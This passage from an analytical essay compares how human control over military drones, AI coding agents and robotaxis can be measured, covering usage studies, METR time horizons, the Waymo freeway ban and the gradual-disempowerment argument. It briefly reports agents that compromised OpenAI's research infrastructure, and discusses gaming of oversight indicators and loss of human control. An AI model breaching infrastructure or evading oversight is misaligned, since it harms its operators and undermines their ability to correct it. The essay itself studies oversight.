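This design lets a state commit itself to a record on the day of the attack without disclosing it, because a hash reveals nothing about the attack. The state can then show the record to investigators years later. The gap between the two time stamps would also show how long the weapon took to fire after the command, but the first indicator in the table also includes the missile's flight time to the target.

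The proposal fits large armed drones that fire missiles and return to base better than it fits FPV drones, because an FPV drone destroys its recorder on impact. Registering and inspecting every weapon would also be a huge task in a country that builds nearly two million drones a year. Putting recorders only on the consoles would be more practical. They would expose version 4 of the invented drone, because its console would have recorded no command for a vehicle that the software had picked. But investigators would first have to connect each wreck or crater to a specific console, which may be impossible on a crowded front.

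A sealed record can also be genuine and still show very little control. The hash proves that nobody changed the record later, but an army could stage the scene in front of the camera. More commonly, the record would show a real person approving a target after a few seconds. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to prevent this with a strict standard that the commander must have enough information "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, that would forbid a commander to rely on the outlines in version 2 of the invented drone, long before the software picks any targets, and few armies would accept it now.

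*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes doing some of the checking before the attack. The system would reject intelligence whose origin it couldn't verify and record which data each attack relied on. If the weapon had no connection, its authority to act would lapse outside the permitted area, period or target class. These limits wouldn't stop version 4 from choosing an armoured vehicle inside the permitted area, but they would create a record if a unit kept widening that area, because it would have to write each new boundary into the mission.

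Keeping a record of what a machine does is different from supervising it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) makes this point about civilian systems under the EU's AI Act, which requires logging and human oversight as separate duties.

### Why inspectors can't just measure the weapon

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz stress that such checks rest on physical measurements that experts from both sides can repeat, and that AI has no equivalent. Switching on a drone's search mode doesn't change its weight. Methods for reading a neural network's inner workings aren't yet mature enough to provide proof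 that experts would generally accept.

One proposed substitute is to build the proof into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could use this to show each other that their drones require a human in the loop "in some sense". That wording leaves open the hardest part, which is defining the rule the chip would enforce. The hardware would also have to be in the computers that drones actually use. Ruberry notes that the Nvidia module in the Zaporizhzhia drone isn't sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. A guarantee that only military suppliers installed would have missed it.

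Monitoring large data centres would also miss such drones, whose task of recognising a propane tank is very narrow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

In a later text, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together deter cheating. They expect intelligence agencies to notice any prohibited activity large enough to be a serious strategic threat. That is plausible for a secret programme to build thousands of new autonomous weapons, but less so for creep, where thousands of weapons are already openly in service and only an update has to be hidden. Detection then has to rely mostly on inspections and records.

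### Secrecy and gaming

Armies have good reasons to keep some of these figures secret. An enemy could use the share of attacks completed after link loss to judge how well its jammers work, and the distance at which pilots mark targets to work out how far the jamming needs to reach. An army could instead give exact figures to a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector and publish only whether any indicator had passed its limit. The public would have to trust the committee or inspector, but the figures might be safe to release once both sides had replaced the equipment.

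Once a figure has consequences, people will also try to improve it without improving control. If a headquarters requires at least a minute per approval, an officer can open the file, wait and press the button. Units can list a second operator who never looks at the screen. A drone's link may count as active even though the signal is too weak to carry usable video. Officers can also raise the rejection rate by rejecting a few proposals that hardly matter.

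Indicators are harder to fake when they are paired. A longer approval time is more convincing if reviewers also catch more of the wrong proposals that testers plant, and a low number of drones per pilot is more convincing if the logs show that each pilot steered. Public signs can be paired in the same way. STM could easily rewrite its brochures after the Libya report, but a user who removes a drone's antenna can no longer steer it. A change that is hard to fake deserves more weight than a change of wording, though investigators can still misread its purpose.

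### How many false alarms?

Even honestly reported figures will produce false alarms. Suppose analysts follow 200 weapons whose autonomy hasn't changed, using all ten indicators, and each indicator has a 5% chance of giving a false signal in a year. If one signal is enough for an alarm, about 80 of the 200 weapons will set one off. Requiring two signals reduces that to about 17, and requiring three reduces it to about two.

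These figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic. Heavier jamming, for instance, can change the time to impact, the share of attacks completed without a link, and the wording of the next tender all at once. One company's advertising campaign could also shift several of the public indicators together.

Requiring more signals also means missing more real cases. If a unit gives each pilot four drones instead of one, the number of drones per operator may be the only signal that changes at first, and a rule requiring three signals would miss it. The right number depends on what an alarm leads to. A ministry can easily check a single signal by asking the unit for its logs, so it can tolerate many false alarms. A journalist or campaign group should wait for several signals from different kinds of source, including at least one about how crews used the weapon, before publicly accusing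 an army of fielding autonomous weapons.

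## Can the same indicators track civilian AI?

AI agents and driverless cars are good places to test the military indicators because companies that run software for millions of customers can record what a drone crew usually can't, such as when a person last gave an instruction, what the machine did next and whether anybody stopped it. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to do tasks such as editing files, running code or sending emails. Several of the indicators have close civilian counterparts, but the companies with the best records have a conflict of interest because they also sell the products.

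### How long do agents run before a person steps in?

The most detailed public figures on supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. It also sells access to Claude through an interface that other companies use to build agents, but there it sees only single actions and can't reliably link them into sessions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the interactions and researchers didn't read them.

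Anthropic measured how long Claude Code's turns last, from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. This is similar to measuring how long a drone flies without human input. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds over several months, so tracking only the median would have missed the growth in autonomy among the longest turns. The longest one in a thousand grew from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026.

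The longest turns then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of people and projects. Similarly, if an army trained thousands of new pilots, average human control could rise even if every experienced pilot was leaving more to the software.

Running time is also a worse measure for software than for drones. Multiplying a drone's speed by the time since the last input gives the distance it has flown unsupervised. A faster model can do twice as much work as a slower one in the same minute, so turns can get shorter even as people delegate more work.

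### More automatic approval and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch this off, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic's study covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are unusual, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before then. The figures don't show that an ordinary user would loosen control in the same way.

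Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users could also be leaving the agent unsupervised in some sessions. For example, they might approve everything automatically in 40% of their sessions and check each action in the other 60%. If they interrupted 15% of turns in the sessions they checked and none in the automatic ones, the overall rate would still be 9%. A separate interruption rate for automatic sessions would show which explanation is right.

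Many interruptions aren't checks either. In 32% of cases, people stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. Others stopped it because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Claude also stopped by itself to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A drone that has lost its link can't ask anyone. Asking is a safeguard only if the software detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

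Of almost a million individual actions by customers' agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

OpenAI has published a close counterpart to the number of drones per pilot. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once, while 28.6% of the OpenAI employees using Codex ran five or more at once at some point. These figures use each user's peak, which captures moments when several agents might need attention together better than an average would.

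OpenAI's heaviest users, at the 99th percentile, ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. If one of them spent an eight-hour workday only supervising, each hour of agent work would get less than seven minutes of attention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's whole research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

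These numbers measure how much people delegate, but not how carefully they check the results. Someone can run five agents responsibly if automatic tests catch most of the mistakes. But Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally "fried" from supervising several agents at once, so some may be checking less.

Commercial incentives affect which figures companies publish. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every metric in the Codex study comes from OpenAI. The company has a commercial reason to publish high numbers of agents per person, which help sell Codex, but not the number of mistakes users missed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in advising governments not to require human approval of every action, because such a rule would make its product slower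 to use. The advice may still be right, since approving actions by reflex adds little control, but it would be more convincing with data on missed errors.

Organizations other than the AI's developer can also collect such data. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code activity records with productivity measures from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Customers could keep their own logs and compare them with the developer's claims, whereas people outside an army can't make this comparison for its drones.

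### What do METR's time horizons measure?

The best-known chart of AI progress measures ability, so it can't show how much autonomy people grant. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

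The hours in a time horizon are human working time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent usually needs much less time for the same work, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that it can work alone for 27 hours, though people often read it that way. A horizon is more like the maximum range in a drone's brochure, except that an outside organisation measured it.

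The individual figures are also imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, which is roughly a year of progress at the current doubling rate. The trend is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

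Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Anthropic compares Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with the longest turns in Claude Code, at about 42 minutes, and suggests that users grant models less latitude than they could handle. The comparison doesn't support this, because the horizon measures how long tasks would take a human, while turn length measures how long Claude works. Claude might do five hours of human work in ten minutes, in which case a 42-minute turn could contain far more than five hours' worth. Anthropic also warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is a poor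 standard for what a model can handle, since few people would let an agent work unsupervised on their customer database if it failed half the time.

Some evidence suggests that real work is much harder for agents than METR's tests. OpenAI found that more than half of successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work. The extrapolation uses a different index of model ability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, a rising horizon is best treated as an early sign that people could delegate more, and finding out whether they have requires usage data.

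### Did anything warn of the Waymo ban?

Outsiders can watch driverless cars operate, and the cars also have a longer history of official reporting. From the mid-2010s, California required companies testing them to report mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time the software gave up control or a test driver had to take over for safety.

Disengagements measure human intervention, but they are easy to misuse. A company can improve its disengagement rate by testing on quiet roads, and the company itself judges whether a driver's takeover was necessary. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported one of the lowest rates of any large test fleet for 2022. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. The disengagement reports had shown no sign of such a failure. Cruise had a strong motive to hide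 it, and later admitted giving a federal regulator a false report about the crash.

Once the driver's seat is empty, the remaining human control is remote assistance, in which staff in an office advise a car that can't handle a situation by itself. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's cars needed help every 2.5 to 5 miles, while the company's chief executive said that they got it only 2 to 4% of the time. These figures can both be true. At an average of 10 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in 15 to 30 minutes, so help 3% of the time would mean 27 to 54 seconds per request. A company can choose whichever figure sounds better, so regulators would need the number of requests, their length and the number of cars each assistant handles.

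On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101, but it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

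Neither disengagements nor requests for help would have given good warning. California's disengagement reports cover testing, not commercial service. More fundamentally, a car that doesn't detect a closure won't stop or ask for help because of it, so its mistake may not appear in either count. If software becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, requests for help will fall and the cars will look more reliable.

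The warning came from repeated incidents of the same kind. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in 2026. The overall safety record would have been reassuring, since Waymo's published safety analyses show far fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. A fleet can be much safer than people on average and still be bad at construction zones, just as the Patriot's good record over thousands of sorties hid its errors when it fired.

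The ban shows the advantage of permits that specify where a machine may operate. Six days after the incident on Route 101, the DMV withdrew permission for one setting and left the cars on city streets. By contrast, the public waited at least two years to hear of Ukraine's reported "Terminator mode" test. The ban didn't catch creep, though, because California had openly permitted driverless rides.

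### Earned trust or complacency?

People may check a machine less because it has become more reliable, and then less checking is sensible. A programmer who reads every line from an agent that hardly ever makes mistakes is wasting time. The trade-off can be written as a simple rule, under which a check is worthwhile if

**chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of a missed error > cost of the check**

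Suppose a review takes two minutes and catches every error. The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of an error | Cost of missing it | Average saving from a review | Worth two minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, ordinary change | 1 in 20 | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |
| Better version, ordinary change | 1 in 100 | 60 minutes | 0.6 minutes | No |
| Better version, change to customer records | 1 in 100 | 600 minutes | 6 minutes | Yes |

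A user who has learned what the agent does well will stop reviewing ordinary changes but keep reviewing the customer records, while a complacent user will stop reviewing both. The total number of reviews falls in either case, so telling the two apart requires looking at what each user still reviews.

Anthropic's data look slightly worrying by this test. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. But complex tasks aren't necessarily risky, and Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Comparing human involvement in risky and harmless actions would be more informative.

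A careful user should check a program more after a serious mistake or a major update, since trust in one version isn't evidence about the next. Anthropic found that Claude's longest turns lengthened gradually, without jumps when new models came out, and suggests that heavy users were building up trust. That fits earned trust if they were slowly learning what Claude could do, but it also fits complacency, in which people relax because nothing has gone wrong lately. A user who switched on automatic approval for one model may also leave it on for the next, more capable one. The permission then covers actions that the user never considered, which would be autonomy creep in a civilian product.

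The best evidence for earned trust comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The military sources almost never report results alongside supervision. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over all sessions.

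A stronger test would be to plant known errors, as an army could do with target proposals. A company could insert faulty changes into a safe copy of its code and see whether users catch as many after months of experience as they did at the start. It would have to follow the same people, because a comparison of beginners with veterans would leave out the beginners who gave up before becoming veterans. If the catch rate holds steady while approvals become automatic, the users' trust is probably earned.

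The rule in the table works best when the person who skips the check also suffers from the mistake. A programmer who misses a bug usually has to fix it. But a drone pilot who saves 20 seconds by skipping a check doesn't suffer if the target turns out to be a civilian, and passers-by share the risk of a robotaxi's errors without having agreed to it. Efficiency is therefore a weaker defence of reduced checking for weapons and cars than for code, even if the machines are equally reliable.

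### Who can see the change, and who can reverse it?

The fields differ most in whether outsiders can see the machine being used.

| Question | Military drones | AI agents | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs? | Units and ministries, or nobody if the drone destroys them | Developers, and partly their customers | Operators, who report some events to regulators |
| Can outsiders see the use? | Sometimes, in wreckage and released video | Rarely, because the work happens in private accounts | Often, because it happens on public roads |
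| Who has a reason to hide it? | The army, from its enemy | Companies, from competitors and critics | Companies, from regulators and customers |
| Can people take the task back? | Yes, but the enemy may punish them for it | Quickly in the settings, more slowly once staff and skills have gone | Yes, through permits |

War makes armies secretive, but their enemies also examine wrecked weapons and publicise what they find. By contrast, if an AI agent makes a bad change to a company's code, the change may stay inside the company, where competitors can't inspect it. In this respect AI agents could be harder to monitor than Russian drones, although their logs are far better.

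Access for inspectors only partly solves this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company evidence, and METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as the public would have to trust an inspector with access to an army's flight logs. The agreement let METR disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Military inspectors could copy this condition.

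Reversing a delegation can be less complete than it looks. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it restricted work with one model, Astra, because it might be able to carry out cyberattacks. Computing power for that class of model fell by a further 59% in the following week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed machines and made up about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly fell. A limit on one type of drone could similarly lead units to use another, so a regulator should record the whole fleet's activity as well as that of the restricted type.

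### Could small delegations add up to a loss of human influence?

If people can always take tasks back, creep is a series of correctable mistakes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this possibility could disappear for society as a whole without any AI seizing power. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
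2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work and judgement. Competition pushes each organisation to use it, even if its leaders would prefer to wait.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to respond to them, so wages, votes and protests lose some of their force.
4. The changes reinforce each other. Companies that depend on AI may use their wealth to influence the state, for example, which then becomes less able to regulate them.

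The result could be a permanent loss of human influence that nobody chose. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call dangers of this kind systemic risks and note that responsibility for them is spread over many people and systems. Armies illustrate the first step. A ruler who needs soldiers has to keep enough of them loyal, and some may refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would let a ruler depend on far fewer people.

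One objection is that delegating a task doesn't mean losing influence over it. A client who hires a good lawyer usually gains influence, and AI that reliably served its users could warn them about the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. A possible reply is that reliable AI doesn't remove competition. A company might know that automation will weaken everyone's bargaining power and still automate, because its rivals will.

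Critics can also doubt that institutions care for people mainly because they need their labour, since pensioners do little paid work but have legal rights, property and votes. This is a serious objection, but pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their position is weak evidence of how people would fare in a society that needs hardly anyone's work. The theory also has no agreed measure of "human influence". Without one, supporters can count almost any use of AI as evidence, which makes the theory very hard to refute.

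The usage figures for agents are weak evidence either way, because they show that people delegate more, which both sides expect. The theory would gain support if an organisation tried to take a task back after a failure and couldn't, because the staff had gone or the costs would ruin it. It would also gain support if officials overruled an AI system less and less often, although independent tests showed no fall in its error rate. A third sign would be governments responding less to voters as they relied less on taxes from wages, though political scientists would have to rule out other causes.

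The theory would be weaker if regulators and companies regularly withdrew tasks from AI despite real losses, or if people used AI to win more disputes with powerful institutions. The freeway ban is a small piece of evidence against the theory, since a state agency overruled a large company within a week. But it was an easy case, because other drivers could film the cars, human drivers could take over the journeys, and Waymo kept its business on city streets. The evidence would be much stronger if a regulator restricted an AI service after most of the people who used to do the work had left.
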